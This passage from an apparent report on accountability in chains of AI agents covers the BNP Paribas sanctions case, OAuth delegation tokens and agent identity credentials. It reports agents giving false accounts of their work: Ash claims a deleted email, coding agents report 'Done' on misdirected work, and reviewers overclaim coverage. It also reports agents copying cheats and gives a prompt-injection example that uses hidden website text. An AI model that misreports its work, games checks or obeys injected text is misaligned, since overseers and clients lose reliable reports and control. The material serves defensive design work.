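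In another setting, the agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read the message when it ordered. The researchers reran the failed attempts on Opus 5 with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, and 73% of the reruns honored the request. In reruns with no changes, 46% did, so the rule accounts for only part of the 73%. Putting one agent in charge of ordering resulted in 47%, almost the same as making no changes.

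A lead did help with the computing budget, where somebody had to decide which jobs mattered most. In the meal and trip scenarios, the agent placing the order lacked information, and a lead that hasn't read its messages lacks it too. At a simulated clinic, agents on Opus 5 frequently had all the facts about an urgent patient but still did not book an appointment that day. Stricter booking instructions raised their success rate from about 71% to 95%.

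The furniture maker's loss could have any of these causes. If B never received the rule about customer data, a required message would help. If B received the rule and ignored it, another message would add little, and someone would need the power to block the transfer.

### Reports of work that did not happen

A delegator often knows only what a sub-agent reports. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat service and control of their own virtual computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash, which had a different owner, and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. With the researcher's approval, it instead reset its email program, which cut off its own access to email, and then reported that the password was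 gone. Ash's owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

Danske's employees knew that some of their answers to correspondents were false, but an agent can give a false answer, even in a signed attestation, without intending to deceive. Shapira and colleagues warn that such a report becomes a false record that people and other agents rely on for later decisions.

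They looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often it happens. Later work suggests that the problem also occurs when agents are not under attack. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, sent its code to the wrong place and reported "Done." The tests were genuine, so a delegator that checked only the tests would have missed the error.

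Adding sub-agents does not solve this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), six models reviewed sets of documents in 1,200 runs, half of which required them to use sub-agents. With sub-agents they read more of the material, but when a review was incomplete, the final report still tended to claim full coverage or not mention the gap. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) gives an example of how a gap can arise. A sub-agent could not open a World Bank page because the site barred automated visitors. It did not report this, so the delegator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. According to *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), a weaker sub-agent's summary also often omits a warning sign that a stronger delegator would have noticed in the original.

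Ash's owner learned the truth by checking the mailbox instead of asking Ash again. The equivalent for the order file would be to ask the twelve carriers what they had received.

### Hiring people through RentAHuman

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people for physical and online tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job posts publicly visible on February 20. Software had placed 99 of them (32.7%) through channels meant for programs. This does not prove that an AI agent chose to hire anyone, because a person can write a script that posts jobs. Some accounts published posts a minute or less apart, which suggests automation but does not show who decided what to post.

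Two coders independently looked for abuse and sorted what they found into six kinds:

- opening accounts for fraudulent use (8 posts);
- impersonating someone (4);
- gathering information about places or people (12);
- manipulating social media (5);
- getting around login security (1);
- abusing referral bonuses (5).

People using the ordinary website placed some of these posts, so not all of the abuse was automated. Mehta and Deshkumar's median price of $25 per worker covers nearly all the posts, including the harmless ones. The medians for the six kinds of abuse ranged from $1 to $60.

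They then wrote seven simple screening rules, such as searching for certain words or for very cheap jobs that needed many workers. The rules flagged 52 posts, or 17.2%, and the researchers judged 51 of these abusive and one harmless. That is a good result for such crude rules, but it may be too favorable because the researchers wrote the rules after labeling the same posts and did not test them on new ones. The six categories add up to only 35 posts, not 51, and the researchers do not explain the difference. A careful abuser could also reword a post to avoid the rules.

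The workers were in much the same position as C, which may be unable to ask the furniture maker anything. The site's data listed the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 that software had placed. A worker also saw only the immediate task. One automated system asked people to phone an organization, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address where software collected it. The request looks harmless, but a worker can't tell from it whether the answer is for a directory or for someone planning a burglary.

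By contrast, the people and programs hiring workers often asked for evidence. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 later listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, and found that 37% asked for a photograph as proof of the work and 31% asked for proof of the worker's identity. Only 72 listings labelled the hirer as an agent or bot. Users or the site supplied these labels, so the count may miss some agents, and it cannot show whether agents were hiring less than in February.

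The site held payments in escrow, but this protects only workers who have been formally hired. One of the February researchers applied for a small social-media job, did the task and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. Of the 37 posts marked complete, 35 showed no hired worker. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that other posters were also collecting free work, although one trial cannot show how common this was.

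### Contracts, payment and penalties

Each of these settings resembles part of a chain that crosses company boundaries:

| Setting | What it shares with such a chain | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues' teams | Divided work, and agents that see only their own part | Separate companies, contracts and payment |
| Vaid's teams and networks | Agents that build on work an automatic check has accepted | Payment for accepted work and penalties for cheating |
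| Paliskara and colleagues' groups | Agents that serve different users | Contracts between the users and a duty to pay for harm |
| Shapira and colleagues' agents | Different owners, outsiders and reports that are hard to check | Hiring and payment |
| RentAHuman | Strangers, prices and escrow | AI agents as the workers, and a visible second hop |

A contract could supply some of what the experimental teams lacked by naming who checks the finished job and giving that party access to B's and C's records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends agreed standards of conduct, a named arbitrator and a period in which either side can cancel a high-value deal. These terms would help the furniture maker dispute the $9,400 booking, but not recover the order file.

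Payment could make cheating more or less common. Vaid's agents copied cheats even though they earned nothing by it, and a company that is paid for every accepted job has less reason to stop them. But a company that loses money on rejected jobs has a reason to choose a more honest model, and the results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that the choice of model can matter more than any warning.

A penalty affects how an agent behaves only if its company then changes the agent's software or instructions. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that the threat of a bad reputation weakens when a good record is quick to rebuild under a new identity. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) says that promises mean little from an agent that its operator can create or shut down at any time.

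Researchers have begun to build experiments with these missing parts. In *Diagon* (2026), a test market, agents post tasks, bid on each other's tasks, decide how much to pay and build reputations. No agent may do its own task, so every job involves a hire. Researchers could use a market like this to test the furniture maker's case directly. They could give each B the budget and the order file, tell half of the Bs that their company must pay for C's mistakes, and count how many in each group pass on the telephone numbers.

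## BNP Paribas and payments with the names removed

In 2014 BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, pleaded guilty to moving at least $8.8 billion through the United States for parties under US sanctions. American banks handled the payments without knowing whose money it was, because BNP Paribas had left names out of the payment messages or arranged for another bank to appear as the sender. An AI agent can create the same problem if it passes on a task without saying who ordered the work or what limits apply.

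### How Sudanese banks disappeared from the messages

American banks run dollar payments from abroad through software that searches each message for countries under embargo and for people and companies on a US Treasury blacklist. The software can search only what the sender wrote, so a message that doesn't mention Sudan gets through.

BNP Paribas exploited this from at least 2004 to 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's statement of facts, which the bank accepted as true. Most of the money was Sudanese and went through the bank's Geneva subsidiary, which by 2006 managed the bank guarantees behind about a quarter of Sudan's exports. Sudanese banks told Geneva to send payments "without mentioning our name", and some gave the embargo as the reason. Employees often stamped these orders "ATTENTION: US EMBARGO" and then did as the customer asked. Until 2004, the bank had a written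 policy of leaving Sudanese names out of messages to American banks.

The Geneva subsidiary also used what its employees called satellite banks. These were outside banks, neither Sudanese nor American, and nine of them had dollar accounts in Geneva by January 2005, according to the *Settlement Agreement* between BNP Paribas and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC. A payment from Sudan then took two steps:

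1. The Sudanese bank moved dollars from its account in Geneva to a satellite bank's account there. Both accounts were on BNP Paribas's own books, so no message went to the United States.
2. The satellite bank sent the same amount to the intended recipient through a US bank, without mentioning Sudan. It often waited a day or two, so that nobody in the United States could link the two transfers.

The US bank saw an ordinary foreign bank sending dollars. US rules require banks to ask about nested banks for some accounts, but asking would have helped only if the foreign bank had answered honestly. BNP Paribas had the information in its own files, where some account-opening forms gave the purpose as moving dollars for Sudanese banks. In August 2005 a compliance officer in Geneva warned colleagues that the practice circumvented the embargo. A senior executive from Paris dismissed such concerns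 at a meeting the next month and asked that nobody take minutes.

### Blocked payments sent again

BNP Paribas also lent dollars to Cuban companies and hid the Cuban names even from its own New York branch, which handled more than 96% of the transactions. In February 2006 employees forgot to remove the names from three payment messages. The New York branch blocked two of the payments, and an unrelated US bank blocked the third. BNP Paribas deleted the Cuban names, combined the three payments into one and sent the total through the unrelated bank, which did not know it had already blocked part of the money.

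In 2004, after regulators had criticized BNP Paribas's New York branch, executives decided to send payments for sanctioned countries through the unrelated American bank instead. A law firm had suggested, wrongly, that BNP Paribas might then escape penalties, although the American bank would still have to block the payments. An internal email from January 2006 described the problem as "in some ways shifted onto" that bank. BNP Paribas had therefore left the job of stopping the payments to a bank that lacked the information to do it.

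### A correct name that revealed nothing

In the Iranian case, the payment messages BNP Paribas sent to American banks correctly named the customer, a company registered in Dubai, but did not mention that its owner was Iranian.

In January 2012 a correspondent bank in the United States stopped a $500,000 payment and asked whether the company had any link to Iran. According to OFAC, BNP Paribas sent the question to the company and received a denial from an email address that belonged to an Iranian energy group. A compliance officer in Paris approved the denial without looking at the customer's file, which contained a handwritten note reading "Iranian ownership". BNP Paribas processed another 64 payments for the company that year, worth more than $292 million.

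Other banks did discover the connection, though they could not have learned of it from the company's name alone. A British bank blocked one of the company's payments in December 2011. The following month, the US branch of a German bank rejected another because its own research showed that the company was "controlled from Iran".

### The sums and the penalty

The total in the plea has four parts:

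| Payments | Period counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sudanese parties | July 2006 to June 2007 | $6.4 billion |
| Cuban parties | October 2004 to early 2010 | $1.747 billion |
| The Dubai company | December 2011 to November 2012 | $586.1 million |
| An Iranian oil company | 2009 | $100.5 million |
| Total | | $8.8336 billion |

The amounts leave out some of what BNP Paribas hid. They include Sudanese payments only from when the bank's own policy acknowledged that US sanctions applied to foreign banks, Cuban payments from when it received legal advice saying the same, and the Dubai company's payments from the British bank's warning. The Money Laundering Bulletin's *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches* gives a much larger figure, more than $190 billion in disguised transactions, and the Export Law Blog attributes $160 billion to Iranian customers. However,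 until November 2008 US law allowed American banks to handle some Iranian dollar payments between foreign banks, so the larger figure may include payments that were legal at the time.

BNP Paribas agreed to pay a total of $8.97 billion, according to BNP Paribas Fortis' *BNP Paribas Reaches An Agreement With The American Authorities* (2014). The federal plea included a forfeiture of more than $8.8 billion and a $140 million fine, according to the US Department of Justice. The penalty was therefore slightly larger than the payments counted in the plea, and almost certainly far more than the bank had earned from them.

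The authorities also barred the bank from clearing dollars directly for certain businesses, mainly oil, gas and commodity finance, for a year from January 2015. The Money Laundering Bulletin reports that the bank's New York and London offices could not clear dollars as correspondents for unrelated banks for two years. The US Department of Justice says thirteen employees had to leave, including the group's chief operating officer.

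Unlike HSBC, BNP Paribas pleaded guilty. The US Department of Justice attributed this to the length of the misconduct and the bank's failure to cooperate fully. BNP Paribas provided no useful records from Geneva until May 2013, more than three years after investigators first contacted it, and much of the text was blacked out because of Swiss secrecy law. The delay made it harder to charge the individuals and satellite banks involved.

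### Why the settling bank never saw the customer

Many of these payments used a legitimate method that already kept customers' names from the bank in the middle. In an ordinary transfer, one message passes from bank to bank with the customer's details in it. A cover payment uses two messages. Suppose the importer's bank pays the Ohio supplier this way:

1. It tells the supplier's bank directly to credit the supplier with $20,000 from the importer. On Swift, the network that carries banks' payment messages, this was a type called MT 103.
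2. It tells its US correspondent to move $20,000 to the supplier's bank to cover the payment. This message, an MT 202, named the banks but not the importer or the supplier.

Banks used cover payments to reduce costs and avoid delays between time zones, since the supplier's bank could credit the supplier before the money arrived. But the correspondent could not check the customers against its sanctions list. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages* (2009) warned that banks might choose this format to hide names. OFAC found that several BNP Paribas offices tended to use cover payments for sanctioned customers and more transparent messages for others. According to Finextra, Lloyds, a British bank, had also removed customers' names from payments worth more than $350 million.

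The missing names did not look suspicious, because honest banks left them out too. A missing name would become a warning sign only once every bank had to include names.

### The 2009 message format

On November 21, 2009, Swift introduced the MT 202 COV, a cover message with required fields for the originator (the customer sending the money) and the beneficiary (the customer receiving it). If either field is blank, Swift rejects the message and the correspondent never receives the order. *Transparency and Compliance for U.S. Banking Organizations Conducting Cross-Border Funds Transfers* (2009), guidance from the US bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC, OTS and NCUA), explains the change.

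The regulators accepted that a large bank might be unable to review every message by hand, but it still needed a way to find entries that were "manifestly meaningless", such as random letters where a name should be. They did not expect correspondents to verify the names.

The sender still chooses the type of message. The older MT 202 remained available for transfers between banks on their own account, so a dishonest bank could use it for a customer's payment and leave out the names. The regulators therefore told correspondents to consider a respondent's failure to use the new format when assessing its risk. The Payments Market Practice Group's *Cover Payments* (2024), a set of industry guidelines, adds that a bank in the middle may reject a payment if it finds that the sender used the wrong type of message.

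Banks have since been moving to a newer standard, ISO 20022, in which both messages carry the same unique reference number. This makes it easier to match the correspondent's copy of the customer's details with the copy sent to the recipient's bank. Under the guidelines, those details must not change on the way.

### FATF's rule that names travel with the money

FATF adopted its own rule on names in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, according to CGAP's *The FATF’s Revised Travel Rule*. The rule, now Recommendation 16, requires a payment to carry information about its originator and beneficiary. The first bank must verify its customer's details. Banks in the middle must pass the information on "without alteration" and take reasonable steps to notice gaps. The last bank verifies the beneficiary. This wording comes from FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation*, which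 is not binding.

FATF (2025) revised the rule in June of that year, partly because newer payment companies had made it unclear where a payment began. Responsibility now starts with the institution that receives the customer's instruction. The revision standardizes the details required for cross-border payments above $1,000 or €1,000 between people, including the sender's address and date of birth. The recipient's bank must also look for payments that may have gone to the wrong person. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the changes, and consultation on the draft guidance closed in August 2026, according to FATF (2026).

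Under the revised rule, a bank in the middle may still see only a lump sum. Institutions can settle many customers' payments with a single net transfer, which does not have to carry the customers' names, although each underlying payment does. Under the draft, supervisors should watch for misuse of this exception, but banks in the middle are not expected to break such transfers down into the underlying payments.

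### Missing names and misleading ones

A compulsory field would have exposed some of BNP Paribas's methods but not others:

| Method | What the US bank saw | Effect of a compulsory name field |
|---|---|---|
| Cover payment without the customer's name | Two banks and an amount | Swift rejects a blank field |
| Blocked Cuban payments sent again | One sum, with no Cuban names | Stops a blank, but not a substituted name |
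| Satellite bank | The satellite bank as sender | None, if the satellite bank names itself as the originator |
| Iranian-owned company in Dubai | The company's correct name | None, because the name is true |

The payments for the Dubai company continued for three years after the new format arrived. Software can find a blank field, but it can't tell from the message alone that a plausible name is false or hides someone else. To find that out, the US bank needed BNP Paribas's account records or independent research like the German bank's. Asking BNP Paribas was not enough, because its compliance officer passed on the customer's denial without opening the file.

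For a correspondent that lets its respondent screen names against sanctions lists, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision suggests the cheaper check of rescreening a sample of the payments afterward. This could reveal careless screening, but the satellite banks' names would have passed the second screening too.

### When agent B summarizes the instructions

Suppose the furniture maker tells A to spend no more than $10,000 on freight and to give customers' details only to the carrier that wins the job. A passes both limits to B. B then sends C a summary: book a truck for sixty deliveries, budget $10,000, order file attached.

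Everything in the summary is true, but it leaves out who ordered the work and the limit on the data. C sends the file to twelve carriers because the message contains no instruction against it. B may not have meant to hide anything, because a summary of instructions could leave out a limit by accident, just as a weaker sub-agent's report can leave out a warning sign.

A standard form could catch this kind of omission if it had required fields for the principal, the spending limit, the permitted uses of the data and a reference number for A's original instruction. B would copy these fields unchanged and write the rest of the task in its own words. C would refuse any job with a blank field. The form would have to be used for every job, and if a job had no limit on data, that field would have to be marked "none". Otherwise C could take a blank to mean that no limit applied and would have no reason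 to question it.

If B wrongly enters "none", the form still looks complete. To catch the error, C would have to check with A or the furniture maker, or receive A's original instruction with a credential showing who authorized it. Doing this for every small job might not be worthwhile, so C could reserve it for jobs that involve personal data or actions nobody can undo.

B could also hire another agent, D, which hires C and names its own company as the client. D's company is C's direct customer, so the entry would look correct, just as a satellite bank's name did. The form would have to require the name of the ultimate client, and C would still need a way to verify it.

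B's company may not want C to know its client's name, because C's company could then offer to work for the furniture maker directly. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision allows banks to identify a beneficiary by a code, provided the bank in the middle can easily find the name behind it. A marketplace for agents could keep the name private and let C use a code to look up only the furniture maker's limits. C could then learn that the order file was for the winning carrier alone, but couldn't tell from the form whose customers were in the file.

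## Credentials that show on whose authority a sub-agent acts

A form that names the client and its limits helps C only if C can check the entries. Software standards already let a service check the authority of one agent working directly for a user. For a chain of agents from several companies, most solutions were still drafts or proposals in 2026.

### How OAuth handles one hop

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. Suppose the furniture maker wants A to pay for freight from its account at a payment service:

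1. A asks the payment service for permission to make freight payments.
2. An employee of the furniture maker logs in to the payment service and approves the request.
3. The payment service's authorization server, the software that issues permissions, gives A an access token. This is a digital pass with a limited purpose and lifetime.
4. A presents the token with each payment order.

This works well because the payment service deals directly with both the furniture maker and A. It knows who approved the access and what they approved, and it can cancel the token. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, concludes that OAuth handles one hop well but has no established way to handle several.

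Many companies do not properly identify even the first agent in a chain. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people sharing their passwords with agents, so a service cannot tell the agent from the person. Other agents carry a key that never expires and works for anyone who copies it. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organizations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

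### A token that lists A, B and C

A 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, extends OAuth to later hops. When A hires B, B sends the authorization server two tokens, the one it received from A and one that identifies B. The server checks both and, if its policy allows, issues B a new token. C can then do the same with a token from B. The main fields of C's token might look like this:

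```
{
  "iss": "payment-service-login",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "exp": 1796428800,
  "sub": "furniture-maker",
  "scope": "pay_freight",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-C",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-B",
      "act": {
        "sub": "agent-A"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token and the time it expires. The first "sub" is the party the agents are working for. The outermost "act" names the agent now making the request, and each "act" inside it names an earlier agent, so A is the most deeply nested.

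| What the payment service learns | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|
| C is acting for the furniture maker | That the furniture maker would have wanted this booking |
| B and A handled the task before C | That the authorization server recorded every hop, and that B had permission to hire C |
| C may make freight payments until the token expires | That B passed on the furniture maker's instructions correctly |

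The earlier names don't affect whether C gets access. Jones and colleagues call them "informational only" and tell the service to consider only the current agent and the token's main fields. Even if the payment service knew that B had a bad record, it would have to ignore B's place in the history when deciding on C's request.

The history may also be missing, because the standard allows impersonation, in which C receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from the furniture maker. The payment service would then see an ordinary order from its own customer, much as American banks saw ordinary payments after BNP Paribas had removed the names. The authorization server's operator decides whether to issue a token that names the agents.

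One optional field, "may_act", names a party that may act for the client. If A's token names B in that field, the server can refuse a request from any other agent. This suits a company with a regular freight agent better than it suits a marketplace, where B might not choose C until halfway through the job, and somebody then has to decide whether to approve the choice.

Several engineers have proposed ways to make the history more useful. IETF (2026), an April draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force, where many internet standards originate, notes that token exchange has no standard method for checking that a chain is continuous from one exchange to the next. A June version, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), sets out six ways to record a chain. Some disclose every agent, others only part of the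 chain or only the current agent. Partial disclosure would let B's company keep its suppliers or clients secret, but the payment service could not then examine the whole path itself.

A separate draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), addresses the lack of a consistent way to describe agents across different kinds of token. Without one, two companies could both follow OAuth and still fail to understand each other's records of who hired whom. Both proposals were works in progress, so a company that adopted either could not assume its suppliers would support it.

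### Passing on less authority than one received

Scope attenuation is the rule that each agent may pass on no more authority than it received, and preferably less. Suppose that on a smaller job the furniture maker lets A spend $5,000. A lets B spend $2,000 of this on freight, and B lets C spend $800 of that on one booking. If C makes a mistake or a thief steals its credential, the most either can spend is $800, or 16% of A's limit.

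The rule fails if B can widen a limit without anyone noticing. Suppose B gives C a credential for $4,000. A payment service that checks only C's credential will pay up to that amount. It will still pay if it also checks A's limit of $5,000. B's own limit is $2,000, so the service has to check every link to catch the problem. Under the token-exchange standard, a new token may carry narrower permissions than the old one, but this is not required.

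B can also overspend while obeying the rule at each hop. If it hires three booking agents and gives each one $800, each credential is within B's $2,000 limit, but together they allow $2,400 of spending. To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total of what B has handed out or what its sub-agents have spent.

*Agentic AI in Payments* (September 2026), a discussion paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, explains why it is hard to track how much of an agent's authority is left. The terms of that authority stay fixed once issued, but the amount already used can change between any two payments. A card network checks the available funds each time a customer pays, but when agents use open payment systems, there may be no single intermediary that knows how much authority remains.

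Ordinary OAuth permissions are also too coarse to express such limits. They are short labels, such as "pay_freight", whose meaning each service defines. If B asks for "read" and "write" permission at both the order database and a freight website, its token covers all four combinations, so B can change the furniture maker's orders even though it only needs to read them. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that allows more detailed permissions, and to Transaction Tokens, a proposal for carrying permissions along a chain and narrowing them on the way.

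A low spending limit need not stop an agent from doing honest work, because the agent can ask for a higher one. If the cheapest suitable truck costs $850, C can ask B for a new credential, and B can issue it because B's own limit is $2,000. If the truck costs $2,300, B has to ask A. A person at the furniture maker needs to get involved only if A's limit is also too low.

An agent may want to keep its spending limit private. If C's company learns that B has $2,000 to spend, it has a reason to look for a more expensive booking. B could use the cryptographic proofs GLEIF describes to show that its limit covers an $800 booking without revealing that the limit is $2,000.

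### A credential that names only C's host

C runs on a computer, often one that belongs to a cloud company. Some credentials identify the running program or its host but not the client. The SPIFFE standard, for example, gives a program a short-lived certificate after checking some of its properties. Otsuka and colleagues regard this as the most mature way to identify software, but note that it "authenticates the container and not the content".

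Suppose C's credential names only its host, and 200 agents with different clients share that host. The payment service can confirm that a request came from the cloud company's server, but not which of the 200 agents sent it or whether the furniture maker approved it. If C misbehaves, the service must either block all 200 agents or let C continue.

Kech (2026) likewise argues in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* that a hardware key can prove that a particular agent is running on a particular device, but cannot by itself prove that the agent represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam. A service therefore needs separate evidence of which program is running, which company operates it and who gave it the job.

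### When A cannot revoke C's access

Suppose A discovers at 10:10 that C is leaking customer data. A cancels B's token, but C's token may keep working. Under the standard by Jones and colleagues, each exchange is a single event that does not firmly link the new token to the old one. A company may make canceling one also cancel the other, but the standard does not require it. If C's token expires at 11:00, C could keep its access for another 50 minutes.

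Short lifetimes reduce this risk. One example token in the standard lasts a minute. C would need about 60 of these to work for an hour, and the authorization server could refuse any renewal. This helps only if the server has been notified that A no longer authorizes C. Short lifetimes also stop C's work whenever the server is unavailable.

A payment service can instead check, before it acts, that every credential in the chain is still valid. A could then stop C by revoking B's credential, even though A has no contract with C. But this would also stop any other agents that B had hired for the job, including honest ones. For A to stop C alone, B would have to give A that power in advance or agree to revoke C's credential on request.

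Checking the whole chain for every action takes time, so a service may save the results and reuse them. If it reuses them for five minutes, an agent that makes a request every ten seconds can make 30 more after A has revoked its access. GLEIF leaves open how old a saved result may be and who should bear the loss in the meantime. A five-minute delay might be tolerable for reading a price list but would be too long for irreversible payments.

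### What Agent2Agent and payment mandates cover

According to Otsuka and colleagues, Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol uses digital signatures to reveal tampering but leaves all decisions about identity and permission to other protocols. B and C can therefore follow A2A correctly even if A never allowed B to hire anyone. The survey also lists gaps in how A2A handles consent, permission scope and token lifetime.

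Google announced a separate Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in 2025. As GLEIF describes it, the user creates a mandate, a record of what the agent may buy. The user can confirm a particular purchase or approve rules that let the agent buy later without asking again. The protocol is meant to produce evidence that links the user's intention to the final payment and that the user cannot later deny.

AP2 is for consumers who buy from merchants through an agent. GLEIF's account of it does not explain what should happen when that agent hires another. A signed mandate could be useful further down a chain if B forwarded the original instead of a summary. But the mandate would show only what the furniture maker had approved, and C would need further evidence that B was entitled to use it.

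### GLEIF's Agent Mandate Credentials

GLEIF proposes to connect an agent's authority to an identifiable company. More than 3.4 million legal entities already have one of its identifiers, according to its chief executive, Kech. A digital version, the vLEI, also lets people prove their role in a company. The proposed Agent Mandate Credential would extend this to software.

In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer authorizes an agent to exchange currencies up to a set limit. The agent's credential links to the officer's credential, which links to the company's. A payment would then take these steps:

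1. The agent sends the payment service its instruction and all the linked credentials.
2. The payment service confirms who issued them and that nobody has revoked the agent's authority.
3. It checks that the payment is within the agent's limits.
4. It makes the payment without giving the agent the account's password, and the agent's action goes into a signed record.

A credential like this could limit the kinds, amounts, recipients and dates of payments. The paper is inconsistent about where to put these limits. One passage places them in a separate credential linked to the agent's, and an annex places them in the Agent Mandate Credential itself. GLEIF has not yet defined the exact format, and payment services have no standard way to receive and check the credentials.

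The paper also leaves undecided whether an agent may pass its mandate to a sub-agent or whether every agent needs its own credential from a person. Either rule would solve only part of the furniture maker's problem. If A passes part of its mandate to B, a carrier can trace the money to the furniture maker, but the mandate may not identify the company that runs B. If B's company issues its own credential, the carrier knows whom to contact about B, but not whether the furniture maker approved the job. The carrier would need both the mandate and the credential for B, and both again for C.

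Some checks must also wait until the moment of payment. For example, a government might add a carrier to a sanctions list an hour after A received its mandate. GLEIF therefore separates the credential from a "policy engine", software that decides whether a particular payment may go ahead. A bank, a payment network, an identity provider, a payment startup or the buyer itself could run it. The paper acknowledges that each has commercial reasons to want to do so. GLEIF would also benefit, since wider use of the credentials would make its identifiers more important.

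### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's project on agent identity was still in its early stages in November 2026. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the agency asked how existing identity standards could apply to agents and whether a demonstration would be useful. In the accompanying notice (NIST, 2026), it also sought advice on keeping records that agents' operators could not later dispute, and on defending against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to mislead it.

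The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a description of a conference session. NIST's August post on shared passwords and fixed keys drew on these comments. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October as the second post in the series. By mid-November the agency's cybersecurity center had released a summary of the comments and opened a website for resources. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center's project page, still referred to a "potential" project and invited comments on its scope. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

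The furniture maker therefore could not ask B's company to show that it met a finished NIST standard for agents. It could still ask for practices that NIST already recommends and considers possible with existing technology, such as giving each agent its own identity and using short-lived tokens that work at only one service. These practices would make a stolen token less useful, but the furniture maker would not learn from them how B chooses the agents it hires.

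### Know your agent

"Know your agent", adapted from the banks' phrase "know your customer", means that a bank or merchant should find out who is behind an agent and what the agent may do before dealing with it. GLEIF discusses a 2025 article by David Birch and Jelena Hoffart, who argue that consumers already use agents and that banks will soon need a common way to verify them. Birch and Hoffart also want agents to check the companies and data sources they deal with.

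Companies have begun to sell such checks. Otsuka and colleagues mention Vouched, which applies customer-identification methods to software agents, and HUMAN Security, which helps websites distinguish authorized agents from malicious bots. Products in this market use incompatible credentials and define delegation differently, so a carrier that relies on one vendor may be unable to use an approval that B obtained from another.

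One objection is that checking A reveals nothing about B. Even if the furniture maker knows A's operator, software and spending limit, A can still hire a careless freight agent. Checking B as well does not cover C, especially if B chooses C after the check. The agents' operators are also not the only parties involved. GLEIF reports that Thomas Hardjono of MIT counts five parties in a typical payment by a single agent: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud provider, the payment startup and the bank.

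One reply is to repeat the check at every step, so that A checks B, B checks C and the carrier checks C. This would catch an agent that could not prove who ran it. But A would see only the result of its own check unless B passed on evidence about C, which raises the same difficulty as B's signed reports on C's performance. B's identity also does not reveal how B chooses sub-agents, so a company that wants to know has to examine B's hiring rules.

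An old check on an agent can also become misleading, because B's company might replace B's model or give it new tools without changing B's name. GLEIF suggests it may be more practical to control what an agent may do than to give it a permanent identity. That could work for a payment, where the service only has to check whether the agent has permission. It is less useful when A is deciding whom to hire, because the choice also depends on B's record on earlier jobs, which has to be tied to B's company.

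### Permission and conduct

These methods can show, at best, that an agent had permission to act. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress that knowing which agent sent a request does not show that it may take the requested action for a particular person. They recommend checking permission each time an agent tries to use a tool, such as a payment service or a database, and not only when it first logs in.

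They also recommend checking where the instruction for an action came from. Suppose a carrier's website contains hidden text that instructs visiting agents to upload their client's full order file. C reads the text and obeys. If C has permission to open the file and send messages, its credentials are valid even though the instruction came from a stranger. A system that tracked the source of the instruction could refuse the upload because a carrier's website has no authority over the furniture maker's data.

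Another approach is to keep credentials away from the AI model. GLEIF describes a system by the security company Terminal 3 in which any model may plan a task, but separate software on protected hardware holds the credentials and enforces the rules. The model cannot leak a password it never receives or exceed a limit that the software enforces, but it can still propose a bad action that the rules allow.

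C may also misread its task without outside interference. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can respond differently to identical inputs, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave. The instruction "Find a reliable truck for Tuesday" leaves C to decide how much reliability is worth, and a signature cannot show whether C decided as the furniture maker would have.

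Valid credentials would not have prevented the furniture maker's original losses either, because C had permission to spend the $9,400 and to use the order file. To find out what went wrong, the furniture maker would need the other carriers' quotes and the messages C sent.

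## Reconstructing a chain after a failure: Synapse and the Hugging Face break-in

To trace the bad booking, the furniture maker would need matching records from three companies. When Synapse Financial Technologies, an American company that connected finance apps to banks, went bankrupt in 2024, the records of the companies involved did not match, and more than 100,000 people lost access to their savings. In July 2026 autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done but not who was running them, until OpenAI found the missing evidence in its own systems.

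### Pooled accounts and a single ledger

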